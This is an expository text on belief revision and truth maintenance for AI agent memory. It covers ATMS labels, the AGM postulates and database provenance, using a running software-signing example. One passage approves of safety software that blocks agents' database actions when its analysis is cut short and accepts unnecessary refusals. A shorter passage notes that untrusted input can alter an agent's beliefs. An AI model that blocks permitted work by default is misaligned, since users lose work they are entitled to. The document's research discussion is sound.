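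This is a better argument for recording reasons in general than for labels. De Kleer calls the puzzle artificial and says that conventional truth maintenance systems also avoid repeated inferences and known contradictions. The advantage of an ATMS is that it can hold both solutions, (x, y, z) = (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), in memory together for the program to compare, while a conventional system would have to leave one to look at the other.

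### Labels that grow too large

The first step of the label update can produce very large labels. If a release needs ten libraries to pass, and each is signed with two keys of its own, any choice of one key per library is enough. The release's label therefore contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With twenty libraries, it contains more than a million. A Doyle-style system would store a single IN or OUT for the release in either case.

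De Kleer argued that such cases are rare in practice. He thought the ATMS was usable with 1,000 assumptions, because most combinations in a typical problem are contradictory and a few small nogoods rule them out. He wrote that the system would go through all 2ⁿ environments only if someone did a comparable amount of work setting up the problem, or chose a problem with that many solutions. The ten libraries are a problem of the second kind, and they need only ordinary backup evidence to produce that many solutions. An agent's labels grow fastest when it collects several independent confirmations of each fact, which is normally good practice.

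Dennis DeCoste and John Collins (1991) proposed a remedy, *CATMS*, which compresses labels. The system can turn a derived fact into an assumption. If it does this with "L passes", for example, the label of that fact shrinks to {{L}}, and the label of S becomes {{L, C}} instead of two environments. The system stores separately that {K1} and {K2} each imply L. If the agent asks whether S holds in {K2, C}, the system first adds every assumption that follows, which gives {K2, C, L}, and then finds {L, C} inside it. For the ten libraries, the label of the release shrinks from 1,024 environments to one. The system makes this substitution automatically when a combination step would produce more than about 50 environments.

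DeCoste and Collins compared the two systems inside a program that predicts the behaviour of physical systems from qualitative descriptions. They used two problems, one about liquid flowing between two containers and the other about a mechanical linkage.

| Measure | Containers, ATMS | Containers, CATMS | Linkage, ATMS | Linkage, CATMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average environments per label | 1.73 | 1.15 | 9.91 | 1.46 |
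| Environments in total | 188 | 135 | 4,270 | 810 |
| Running time (seconds) | 36.4 | 33.5 | 479.9 | 244.4 |

Compression halved the running time on the large problem but hardly mattered on the small one. The linkage had inspired the design, so it is a favourable test, although the CATMS program lacked several speed-ups that de Kleer's had. Compression also delays some of the work until a program makes a query, and it doesn't help a program that queries exponentially many environments. A compressed label such as {{L, C}} doesn't show the original evidence, in this case the keys, so a program that needs the underlying checks has to expand it again. The method was still in use in 2024, when *Interactively Diagnosing Errors in a Semantic Parser* applied it in a tool that locates mistakes in software for translating sentences into logical form.

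A cruder remedy is a fixed limit. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes software that checks the changes AI agents propose to make to databases and servers. The software uses assumption-based labels but handles at most 64 observations, and it is designed to block an action if a limit cuts its analysis short. For an agent that can change a live database, some unnecessary refusals are probably acceptable in return for a predictable response time.

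### Several pictures or one

Forbus and de Kleer advise choosing the simplest truth maintenance system that fits the task. A Doyle-style system does its computation each time the assumptions change, whereas an ATMS does it in advance by working out labels. The ATMS is worth the extra computation when a task needs most of the possible solutions, or when the program switches between sets of assumptions very often.

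Some agent tasks need several sets of assumptions at once. He and Yu give the example of a database kept in three copies, of which only the primary accepts changes. If the primary stops responding because it has crashed, promoting another copy restores the service, but if a network fault has merely cut it off, promotion leaves two primaries accepting different changes. An ATMS could store "promotion restores the service" under the assumption of a crash and "promotion creates two primaries" under the assumption of a network fault, and record the two assumptions together as a nogood. An agent that had settled on a crash as the explanation might have no record of the danger. He and Yu's software allows an action only if it is safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out. Otherwise, it runs tests that change nothing.

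The agent can handle conflicting sources, such as Friday's chat remark about K2 and the holder's list, similarly. It can treat "the colleague is right" and "the list is right" as rival assumptions and see that S is allowed only under the first. The labels don't show which source deserves more trust, so some recent memory designs add weights for that.

Comparing plans also requires several contexts, but rarely all of them. In their textbook, Forbus and de Kleer build a planner that rearranges three toy blocks, with an environment for each possible arrangement. Generating all the arrangements in advance meant examining 22 states. A search that generated them only as needed found the same plan after 15, and they expect larger savings on larger problems. For tasks such as engineering design, where the possibilities vastly outnumber those worth exploring, they recommend working in one environment,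 called the focus, and changing it when necessary. An agent could do the same, with its current beliefs as the focus and a second environment only for an alternative it is seriously considering.

Deciding whether S may go out today requires only one current set of beliefs. So does keeping a research paper consistent with its data, the task Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026) study in *AutoResearch*. Their ledger for research agents stores each claim with the alternative sets of evidence that would be enough to support it, much as a label does. It has no nogoods to guide a search and no rival contexts, and it marks a claim as contested when there is contrary evidence. The researchers also ran a Doyle-style and a de Kleer-style system on 3,600 artificial changes to the evidence, and both agreed with the reference answer every time. This would be expected of correct programs applying the same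 rules, but it confirms that when only one current set of beliefs is needed, the choice between the two systems depends on how much computing each needs. The ledger agreed with the reference answer on 3,551 changes, and the researchers traced the other 49 results to details of its record format.

Errors in the recorded dependencies did much more damage. When Kumar and colleagues deleted 5% of the true links from their artificial records, 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn stayed in the manuscript. With 10% false links and no true ones missing, 23.4% stayed. A false link can give a claim's label an extra environment that looks like independent support, so the claim stays when its real evidence is gone. An agent that stored the validity of K2 as two differently worded assumptions would have the same problem, because revoking the key under one wording would leave the other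 in the label of "L passes".

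## The AGM postulates: what a rational change of belief must satisfy

Doyle's and de Kleer's programs work out the consequences of withdrawing a belief, but something else has to choose which belief to withdraw. In the 1980s three logicians asked, more generally, what conditions the result of a belief change must meet to count as rational, whatever procedure the agent uses. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had studied changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors had studied "if–then" sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined their work into what researchers now call the AGM theory, after their initials. The theory still forms the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last revised July 2026).

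### Belief sets and three operations

The theory represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language. An agent's *belief set*, written B, contains everything that follows logically from its members, so B = Cn(B), where Cn(X) is the set of X's logical consequences. An agent that believes "K2 is valid" also believes "K2 is valid or C is infected", and infinitely many other sentences. No real agent has all of these in mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted a belief set as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has drawn the conclusions.

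There are three ways to change a belief set:

- *Expansion*, B + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. It is defined as Cn(B ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, B ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- *Revision*, B ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1992, first published in 1990), Gärdenfors gives the discovery that a measuring instrument is faulty as a reason for contraction. Someone who discovers the fault should give up beliefs based on the readings, but has not learned that those beliefs are false.

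Expansion has only one possible result, but the other two operations usually have several. Suppose the agent believes that K2 is valid and that L passes if K2 is valid. To give up "L passes", it must drop one of those two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which. The AGM theory therefore sets conditions that any acceptable result must satisfy.

### The eight postulates for revision

In the table, ¬p means "not p", ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

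| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | B ∗ p = Cn(B ∗ p) | The new belief set includes everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ B ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | B ∗ p ⊆ B + p | The agent adds only the new information and what follows from it and the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ B, then B ∗ p = B + p | If the news doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them. |
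| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is B ∗ p | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if the news is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, B ∗ p = B ∗ q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | B ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (B ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together produces no beliefs beyond those from learning p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ B ∗ p, then (B ∗ p) + q ⊆ B ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the beliefs held after learning p, learning both together produces all the beliefs that learning p and adding q would. |

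Suppose the agent believes that C is clean, and a new scan finds a malicious script in it. The scan report also names the scanner's version, which conflicts with nothing. Together, the last two postulates require the agent to reach the same beliefs whether it receives both facts in one message or learns of the script first and the version later.

Vacuity causes trouble when news undermines a reason for a belief without contradicting the belief itself. Suppose the agent believes "C is clean" because of Tuesday's scan, then learns on Wednesday that Tuesday's scanner was broken. A broken scanner can pass a clean file, so if the agent treats the news as a revision, Vacuity requires it to keep "C is clean". To respond sensibly, the agent has to add that the scanner was broken and also contract by "C is clean". The postulates don't specify when that contraction is needed. A justification network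 like Doyle's provides this information by recording the link from the scan to the belief.

The postulates also allow an agent to forget far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revision rule that satisfies all eight postulates. It keeps every old belief when the news is consistent with them, and otherwise keeps only the news and its consequences. An agent that followed this rule would forget both keys, the user's name, and the purpose of the release when it learned that C was infected. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further conditions, compatible with the AGM postulates, that protect beliefs unrelated to the news.

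### Choosing what to give up

Revision can be built from the other two operations by the *Levi identity*:

B ∗ p = (B ÷ ¬p) + p

If the agent believes that C is clean and a new scan shows otherwise, it first gives up "C is clean", which leaves it with no opinion about whether C is clean, and then adds "C is not clean". The *Harper identity*, B ÷ p = (B ∗ ¬p) ∩ B, defines contraction in terms of revision. To give up p, the agent keeps only the old beliefs that would survive learning ¬p. A designer therefore needs to build only one of the two operations, revision or contraction.

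For contraction, Alchourrón and colleagues start from the largest subsets of B that do not imply p, called remainders. In the earlier example, leaving aside the derived sentences, the agent can give up "L passes" in two ways: keep the belief that K2 is valid, or keep the rule connecting K2 to L. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the beliefs common to all of them. The agent therefore loses one of these two beliefs if the function picks one remainder, and both if it picks both. This construction produces exactly the operations that satisfy the six basic postulates for contraction.

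The selection function needs some basis for calling one remainder better than another. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature, for instance, would usually rank above a single observation. Written p ≤ q when p is at most as entrenched as q, the ranking has to satisfy five conditions:

1. If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
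2. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p.
3. Either p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q), because giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of them.
4. If the belief set is consistent, the sentences outside it, and only those, rank lowest.
5. Only logical truths can rank highest.

When the agent gives up p, which is not a logical truth, it keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. This rule determines whether an unsupported conclusion stays in memory. Suppose that L passes and that the agent has concluded from Tuesday's scan that it may publish S. It then gives up "C is clean". It still believes it may publish S if "S may go out even if C isn't clean" is more entrenched than "S may go out only if C is clean". A sensible developer would want the opposite ranking, but none of the postulates requires it. Doyle discusses an example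 of Gärdenfors's with the same structure, in which a man may wear his hat only because it is raining or may wear it anyway.

The theory doesn't specify where the ranking comes from, and Doyle doubted that users could supply one. People prefer one belief to another because it is more recent, more specific, more probable or from a higher authority. Each criterion ranks only some beliefs, and the criteria can conflict. On Friday, the colleague's remark that K2 is fine is more recent, but the holder's list has more authority. Doyle and Michael Wellman compared combining such criteria to combining votes, where Arrow's theorem shows that no method can meet all of a few reasonable conditions.

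Ranking kinds of belief may be more practical than ranking individual beliefs. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) describes SNePSwD, a reasoning program that used a partial ranking supplied by its user to decide which belief to drop after a contradiction. One researcher reported sorting beliefs into categories and ranking the categories, which Shapiro thought much easier. An agent's categories could be tool outputs, user statements and the model's own conclusions.

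### The dispute over recovery

Five of the six basic postulates for contraction cause relatively little dispute. The result is logically closed, it contains nothing new, it no longer contains p unless p is a logical truth, it doesn't change if p wasn't believed in the first place, and the wording of p makes no difference. The sixth, Recovery, is meant to prevent needless losses:

B ⊆ (B ÷ p) + p

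If the agent gives up p and then adds it again, all of its old beliefs must return. This is reasonable for someone who believes she has a dollar in her pocket, starts to doubt it and then finds the dollar.

In Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to recovery, a reader sees in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then hears that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only evidence for that was the novel.

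Recovery has this effect because it forces the reader to keep some strange conditional beliefs. While she believed that Cleopatra had a son, she also believed "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from it. That conditional alone doesn't imply that Cleopatra had a child, so the contraction leaves it in place. When the reader later learns that Cleopatra did have a child, she concludes again that Cleopatra had a son. An agent could make the same mistake with the keys. Suppose it gives up "K1 or K2 is valid" after learning that its checking tool was broken, and a build server then reports that at least one of the keys is valid. Under Recovery, the agent would again believe that both are valid.

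Recovery has proved hard to drop without causing other problems. Core-retainment seems weaker, since it requires only that each discarded belief contributed in some way to p, but for belief sets it implies Recovery. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco investigated severe withdrawal, an operation that avoids Recovery. But under it, for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them removes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Finding a plausible way to contract a belief set without Recovery is still an open problem.

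### New information about the same world, or a new world

The AGM theory has no explicit representation of time. It works for revision, in which an agent receives new information about an unchanged situation. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes this from an update, which records a change in the world. In the standard example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If it learns that there is a book, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that a book has since been put on the table, it should update its beliefs without drawing that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there all along.

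The agent starts with two possibilities, a table with only a book and a table with only a magazine. A revision rules out the second. An update applies the change to each possibility, so the agent now believes the table has either only a book or both. The update violates Vacuity, which would require the agent to keep "not both" and infer that there is no magazine, because "there is a book" doesn't contradict what it believed.

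One remedy is to attach a date to each sentence, so that the agent believes "K1 is valid on Monday" instead of "K1 is valid". The table shows three messages about K1 that the agent might receive on Wednesday, and what each means for another package, signed only with K1, that the agent published on Tuesday.

| Message | Change | K1 valid on Monday? | K1 valid on Wednesday? | Tuesday's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
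| The checking tool was broken on Monday | Contraction | Unknown | Unknown | Needs a new check |
| The holder had already revoked K1 before Monday | Revision | No | No | Should not have gone out |
| The holder revoked K1 on Wednesday | Update | Yes | No | Was right at the time |

A memory that overwrites "K1 is valid" with "K1 is revoked" loses the difference between the second and third messages. It would give the right answer about new releases but would not help with an audit of old ones.

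To decide what to believe about Tuesday, when nobody checked K1, the agent needs both the dates and a rule that a key stays valid until its holder revokes it. Even then, one message can require both kinds of change. If the holder revokes K1 on Wednesday and explains that a thief copied it on Monday evening, the agent has to update its belief about Wednesday and revise its belief that Tuesday's signatures could be trusted.

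Researchers agree less on postulates for updates. Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed a separate set, and Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, checked ten update operations from the literature against it. Most of the operations violated most of the postulates, and Herzig and Rifi argued that all but one of the violated postulates were undesirable.

### Does a belief need a recorded reason?

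Truth maintenance and the AGM theory reflect two views of what justifies a belief. On the *foundations* view, which Doyle's system follows, an agent should give up a belief when it loses its last reason for it. On the *coherence* view, which the AGM theory reflects, the agent may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with the others, and should change as little as possible when it learns something new.

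Gärdenfors defended coherence partly on the grounds that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" (quoted by Doyle). He argued that people seldom have to withdraw a justification, so most beliefs would remain justified even if nobody kept records. He and the philosopher Gilbert Harman also cited experiments in which people rarely remembered their reasons and often kept a belief after its evidence had been completely discredited. Gärdenfors added that recorded reasons might be unnecessary, because the entrenchment ranking already contained the information. One belief would count as a reason for another if giving up the first also removed the second.

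Doyle replied that a program doesn't have to imitate human memory to be useful. Nor do recorded reasons prevent an agent from keeping a belief by default. It can store a reason that holds until someone challenges the belief, for example:

⟨– | the user has objected → the user prefers short emails⟩

He pointed out that Gärdenfors had not compared how much computation the two methods need. When no justification uses an out-list, updating a network of reasons takes at most cubic time in the number of beliefs. Revising with a fixed entrenchment ranking can take exponential time in the number of basic beliefs, and the AGM theory doesn't specify how to update the ranking itself. *From Doyle to AGM* reports that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

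Doyle's answer to the claim that reasons are unnecessary applies to library L. If K1 and K2 are equally entrenched, giving up either one leaves "L passes" supported by the other, so under Gärdenfors's definition neither key is a reason for believing that L passes. A system that reconstructed reasons this way would miss them in exactly the cases where a conclusion has backup evidence. Doyle was less certain about the larger dispute. He thought the two approaches had more in common than their defenders allowed, and that neither had been shown to include the other.

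Whether AGM is a coherence theory is disputed. *Providing foundations for coherentism* (1999) proves that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with logically closed belief sets. It attributes the incompatibility to the fact that such sets don't distinguish basic beliefs from derived ones.

Whether an agent's memory should keep the reasons for its beliefs depends largely on how often those reasons fail and how much harm a mistake can do. Gärdenfors's argument is reasonable for a user's taste in emails, which rarely depends on anything the agent could recheck, but weak for software releases, where keys expire, files change and a wrong release can do damage. Storing a link from a conclusion to its evidence takes almost no space, but identifying the right links is difficult, and the experiment with AutoResearch's ledger showed how much harm a few missing links can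 do.

### Belief bases

A real agent can't store an infinite belief set, but it can store a *belief base*, a finite set of sentences that it holds in their own right, and derive everything else. If a derived sentence loses its support in the base, it is automatically no longer believed.

Two belief bases can imply the same beliefs but change differently when the same information is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does.

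An agent that saves "K2 is valid" and "L passes" as two separate notes is in Abe's position. When K2 is revoked, nothing in its store connects the revocation to L. It would do better to save the check and the rule, and derive "L passes" when needed. This works for a rule as simple as the one for L, but if a conclusion took a long investigation to reach, deriving it again each time would be too slow, so the agent has to store the conclusion with the reasons for it.

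Belief bases avoid the problem in the Cleopatra and key examples. Suppose the base contains "K1 is valid" and "K2 is valid". To give up "K1 or K2 is valid", the agent must remove both sentences. If the build server later reports that at least one key is valid, the agent adds only that sentence. Instead of Recovery, belief bases satisfy Relevance, which allows the agent to discard a sentence only if it helped to imply the belief being given up.

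One way to contract a base uses *kernels*. A kernel of p is a minimal set of stored sentences that implies p. If the base contains both keys and the rule for each, "L passes" has two kernels, K1 with its rule and K2 with its rule. To give up "L passes", the agent must remove at least one sentence from each kernel. The sets of assumptions in de Kleer's ATMS labels are these kernels with the rules left out.

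A base can also contain a contradiction without becoming useless. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only contradictory belief set is the one that contains every sentence. An agent whose base contains both "K2 is valid" and "K2 is revoked" still has its other notes, and can repair the base by removing one of the two. Most agents' memory stores are more like such a base than like a belief set.

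### Several changes in a row

The original AGM theory covers a single change. To revise its beliefs a second time, the agent needs a new entrenchment ranking, which the postulates hardly restrict. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997, in which B stands for the agent's beliefs together with their ranking.

1. If q implies p, then (B ∗ p) ∗ q = B ∗ q.
2. If q implies ¬p, then (B ∗ p) ∗ q = B ∗ q.
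3. If p ∈ B ∗ q, then p ∈ (B ∗ p) ∗ q.
4. If ¬p ∉ B ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (B ∗ p) ∗ q.

Under the first postulate, an agent that learns "K1 or K2 is valid" and then "K2 is valid" has the same beliefs as if it had received only the second message. The third and fourth postulates ensure that learning p before q doesn't leave the agent less inclined to believe p than learning q alone would.

The second postulate is harder to accept. If the agent hears that K2 is valid and then that it isn't, the first message should have no lasting effect, which seems right. But suppose one report states that K1 is valid and C is clean, and a later one states that K1 is not valid. The later report contradicts the earlier one as a whole, so the postulate makes the agent also forget what it learned about C. If the agent splits the first report into two facts and learns them one after the other, the postulate no longer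 forces this loss. Memory designs that save one fact per record have an advantage here, provided each record keeps its link to the report.

Researchers still disagree about how rankings should change. Shapiro reports an observation that two sets of postulates for repeated revision, published in 1993 and 1994, amount to chronological backtracking, the inefficient search that truth maintenance systems had been built to avoid. Shapiro cites this as an example of how researchers in belief revision and truth maintenance seemed to ignore each other's publications.

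### Refusing new information

The Success postulate requires the agent to accept every new input. This is dangerous for an agent that reads web pages, chat messages and other programs' output, because anyone who can put a sentence in front of it could change its beliefs. Research on *non-prioritized* belief change drops the assumption that the newest information always takes priority.

In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence to its base and then restores consistency by removing whatever it values least, which may be the new sentence. In credibility-limited revision, the agent first decides whether the input is credible, and changes nothing if it is not. Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a message, for instance a colleague's statement of the deadline but not the accompanying claim about K2. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects any input that contradicts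 a protected set of core beliefs.

Screened revision would handle Friday's chat remark well if the developer chose the core beliefs carefully. The core could contain the rule that a key is invalid on any day when its holder lists it as revoked, and the agent's dated readings of the list. Friday's reading would then rule out the colleague's claim that K2 is valid on Friday. If the holder reinstated K2 on Saturday, the new reading would not contradict the core, so the agent could accept it. If the developer had instead put the undated sentence "K2 is revoked" in the core, the agent would have to reject Saturday's reading.

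The agent can also accept that a message arrived without accepting its content. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, notes that AGM theory captures beliefs such as "K2 is valid" but not the fact that someone informed the agent of it. A memory can store "a colleague said on Friday that K2 is fine" as a premise. This premise is true even if the colleague is wrong, and the agent can use it when deciding what to believe about K2.

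Refusing too much is also a mistake. If the colleague had warned on Wednesday evening that someone had stolen K2, the agent should have taken the warning seriously before the holder updated the list. For software releases, a false warning wastes some time and a false reassurance may do much more harm, so the agent should require better evidence to trust a key than to stop trusting it.

### Postulates as tests

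A developer can't prove that a language model satisfies the AGM postulates, but can turn several of them into tests. The model's answers may vary from run to run, so each test gives a failure rate.

| Postulate | Test | Use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extensionality | Give the same news in two wordings and compare the answers | Yes |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Give compatible facts in one message, then in two, and compare | Yes |
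| Inclusion | Look for new records that neither the old store nor the news supports | Yes |
| Success | Check that the agent acts on a correction | Only for sources it should trust |
| Vacuity | Give unrelated news and check that no old belief disappears | Only if the news reports no change in the world and undermines no reason |
| Consistency | Look for contradictions among the beliefs behind a decision | Yes, but not for the whole store |
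| Closure | – | No, the set is infinite |
| Recovery | Remove a general claim, restore it and check that its old details stay out | Only in this reversed form |

Extensionality is probably the most useful of these postulates, because ordinary language has many ways to state the same fact. If "the holder revoked K2" removes a belief but "K2 is no longer trusted" doesn't, the memory is responding to the wording. Before concluding this, the developer should check that the two messages mean the same thing and come from equally reliable sources.

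Relevance, the condition on belief bases, is another good test. When the agent gives up "L passes", it should still believe that C is clean, because the scan contributed nothing to the belief about L. The test would catch the rule that discards everything, which satisfies all eight postulates for revision.

An agent could pass all of these tests and still publish S on Friday, if its store contains Tuesday's permission but no statement that the permission requires a valid key. The store would be consistent, and the revocation would have changed only the belief about K2. To catch this fault, the developer has to test the reasons for the permission by revoking K1 and checking that the permission stays, then revoking K2 and checking that it is removed.

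## Provenance in databases: computing what a result depends on

A memory that stores conclusions with their reasons needs a source for those reasons. In a truth maintenance system, the problem solver reports them. Database software can calculate them, because a query formally defines how to derive its answer from the stored rows. The calculated reasons are the answer's provenance.

Interest in provenance grew as data moved online. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan explain in *Provenance in Databases* (2009) that users once trusted a database because a few knowledgeable people looked after it. When anyone can copy and combine data, users need to know where it came from to judge an answer.

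The two-key example fits into four small tables: valid keys (K1 and K2), signatures (L by K1 and L by K2), clean files (C) and services (S uses L and reads C). To list the services that the agent may publish, a query *joins* the tables by combining matching rows, such as the signature by K1 and the row that lists K1 as valid. The rows for K1, K2 and C have the labels k1, k2 and c. The other rows don't change during the week, so the formulas below omit them.

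### Why, where and how

In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished *why-provenance*, the source data that influenced a piece of data's existence, from *where-provenance*, the place it was copied from. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) added *how-provenance*, which also records how the query combined the sources. An older notion, *lineage*, lists every row that contributed.

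| Kind | What it records | For S on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | All contributing rows | {k1, k2, c} |
| Why-provenance | Each set of rows that is enough | {{k1, c}, {k2, c}} |
| How-provenance | The combination of rows | k1·c + k2·c |
| Where-provenance | The cell each value came from | The name "S" comes from the services table |

Lineage, the kind of source list most people write, doesn't show whether a result needs all of its sources or only one of them. Green and colleagues give an example of two answers with the same lineage, rows r and s. The query can compute the first answer from r alone and the second from s alone. If r turns out to be unreliable, only the second answer still holds, but the lineage doesn't show this.

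Cheney and colleagues illustrate where-provenance with a travel website. A query lists the agencies that offer boat tours, with their phone numbers. HarborCruz appears because it has a row in the table of agencies and a row for a boat tour to Monterey, but its phone number comes only from the first row. A note that cites only the place a value was copied from would lead a reader to the right phone number, but would not show that the agency had cancelled the tour. A note on L that cites only K2's line in the build file has the same weakness.

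How-provenance also records when a derivation uses the same input more than once. *Query By Provenance* (Deutch and Gilad, 2016) describes a query for trips through South America. One route from Argentina to Brazil crosses the border between them twice, so its formula contains the square of that crossing's label. Why-provenance records only that the trip uses the crossing.

Two queries that always return the same answers can have different why-provenance, for instance if one needlessly looks up an extra row. Cheney and colleagues report that this difference disappears if the software keeps only the minimal sets of rows sufficient to produce each answer. An agent's memory needs the same property. Otherwise, the reasons recorded for a conclusion would depend on whether the agent checked a key directly or in a roundabout way.

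Software can record provenance while it runs a query or reconstruct it later from the source data. Reconstruction saves space but fails if the source data is gone. An agent usually has to record provenance immediately, because tool output may not be available later and repeating a model call may give a different result.

### Calculating with labels

Green and colleagues compute how-provenance with two rules. When a query joins rows, the software multiplies their labels. When a query reaches the same result in several ways, the software adds the labels of those ways. The label 1 marks data that is always available, and 0 marks data that is absent. For the release:

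1. Joining the signature by K1 to the row for K1 gives k1, and joining the signature by K2 to the row for K2 gives k2.
2. Both lead to "L passes", so its label is k1 + k2.
3. Joining that result to the services table and the clean file multiplies it by c.

S = (k1 + k2)·c

When the holder revokes K1 on Wednesday, the agent sets k1 to 0, and the formula becomes (0 + k2)·c = k2·c. On Thursday it also sets k2 to 0 and gets 0·c = 0, so S is no longer in the answer. Green and colleagues prove that this always gives the same result as changing the tables and running the query again. The stored formula does not include k3, so when the agent checks the new key K3 on Friday, the software has to compute the extra term, k3·c.

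The rules work with any *commutative semiring*. This is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey familiar laws of arithmetic: order makes no difference, multiplication distributes over addition, adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. It does not need subtraction. An agent can therefore store one formula and use it to answer several questions by changing what the values and operations mean. For the table, suppose that rechecking K1 takes 2 seconds, K2 5 seconds and C 60 seconds, and that the check of K1 is public, the scan of C confidential and the check of K2 secret.

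| Question | + means | · means | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May S go out? | or | and | Yes | Yes | No |
| In how many ways? | plus | times | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How long is the quickest full recheck? | shorter | plus | 62 s | 65 s | Impossible |
| What clearance does a reader need? | lower | higher | Confidential | Secret | Nobody may see it |

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) uses the third interpretation to find the derivation of a fact with the lowest total weight, and *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) uses the fourth for access control. The third interpretation counts a check twice if the formula uses it twice, although the agent would run it only once.

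The formula contains everything in de Kleer's assumption-based label. Suppose someone adds a redundant rule that S may go out if both keys are valid and C is clean. The formula becomes k1·c + k2·c + k1·k2·c. To simplify it, the software drops repeated terms and exponents, then drops every term that contains another one. That leaves k1·c + k2·c, which is the label {{K1, C}, {K2, C}}. The formula has no equivalent of a nogood, so it cannot record that two assumptions conflict. But a revocation doesn't erase anything, so if the agent keeps the formula and each day's values, an auditor can put in Tuesday's values and find that the release was justified.

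The unexpanded formula also takes much less space than a label. The label for ten libraries with two keys each contained 1,024 environments. The formula (a1 + b1)·(a2 + b2)·…·(a10 + b10)·c has 21 symbols, and a program can evaluate it directly for any of the questions in the table.

Circular rules can make a formula infinite. In the earlier circle between "L passes" and the approved list, the label of "L passes" equals k1 + k2 plus itself, which expands without end. Green and colleagues allow infinite sums for such cases. For yes-or-no questions, the repeated terms add nothing, so the smallest solution is k1 + k2, which becomes 0 when both keys are removed. Bourgaux and colleagues study alternatives that avoid infinite formulas, including one that counts only derivations in which no fact is used to derive itself.

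### Dating a derived fact

The same formula can date a conclusion. For joint use the agent takes the earliest date, because a conclusion is only as fresh as its oldest necessary check. For alternatives it takes the latest date, because it can rely on the freshest one. The value 0 becomes "never". K1's check dates from Monday, K2's from Sunday and C's from Tuesday, so

- on Tuesday, S = earliest(latest(Monday, Sunday), Tuesday) = Monday
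- on Wednesday, S = earliest(latest(never, Sunday), Tuesday) = Sunday
- on Thursday, S = earliest(latest(never, never), Tuesday) = never.

S's verification date is therefore Monday until the holder revokes K1, and Sunday after that. An assumption-based label gives the same dates, but here the agent doesn't have to list the environments first.

The date of a check shows only how long the world has had to change since the agent last looked, so an old check may still be correct. In the example, K1 had the more recent check but failed first. If the agent had dropped S on Wednesday because its evidence was three days old, it would have held back a sound release.

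Some facts also go out of date faster than others. A key can fail at any moment, but "Tuesday's scan found nothing" stays true forever, even if someone later changes C. If S also depended on a software licence that the agent read in March, the formula would date S to March, although licences rarely change. One remedy is to give each check an expiry date and combine those dates with the same formula. Suppose a developer sets key checks to expire after three days and scans after thirty. K1 is then good until Thursday and K2 until Wednesday, so S is good until Thursday, or until Wednesday if K1 fails.

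The agent would then recheck K2 on Wednesday and find it valid. That check would count until Saturday, so if the agent missed Thursday's notice, it could still publish S on Friday. Expiry dates also differ from the dates that memory systems such as Zep record for when a fact began and stopped being true.

### Missing facts and totals

The release rule uses only "and" and "or". A query for keys that passed a check and are *not* on the holder's revocation list requires subtracting one table from another, and a semiring has no subtraction.

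Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen tried to add subtraction to semirings in *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011). They listed 13 laws that ordinary databases obey and showed that no definition of subtraction satisfies all of them in every semiring. Four of the laws leave only one possible definition, and in several useful semirings that definition breaks the law a·(b − c) = a·b − a·c.

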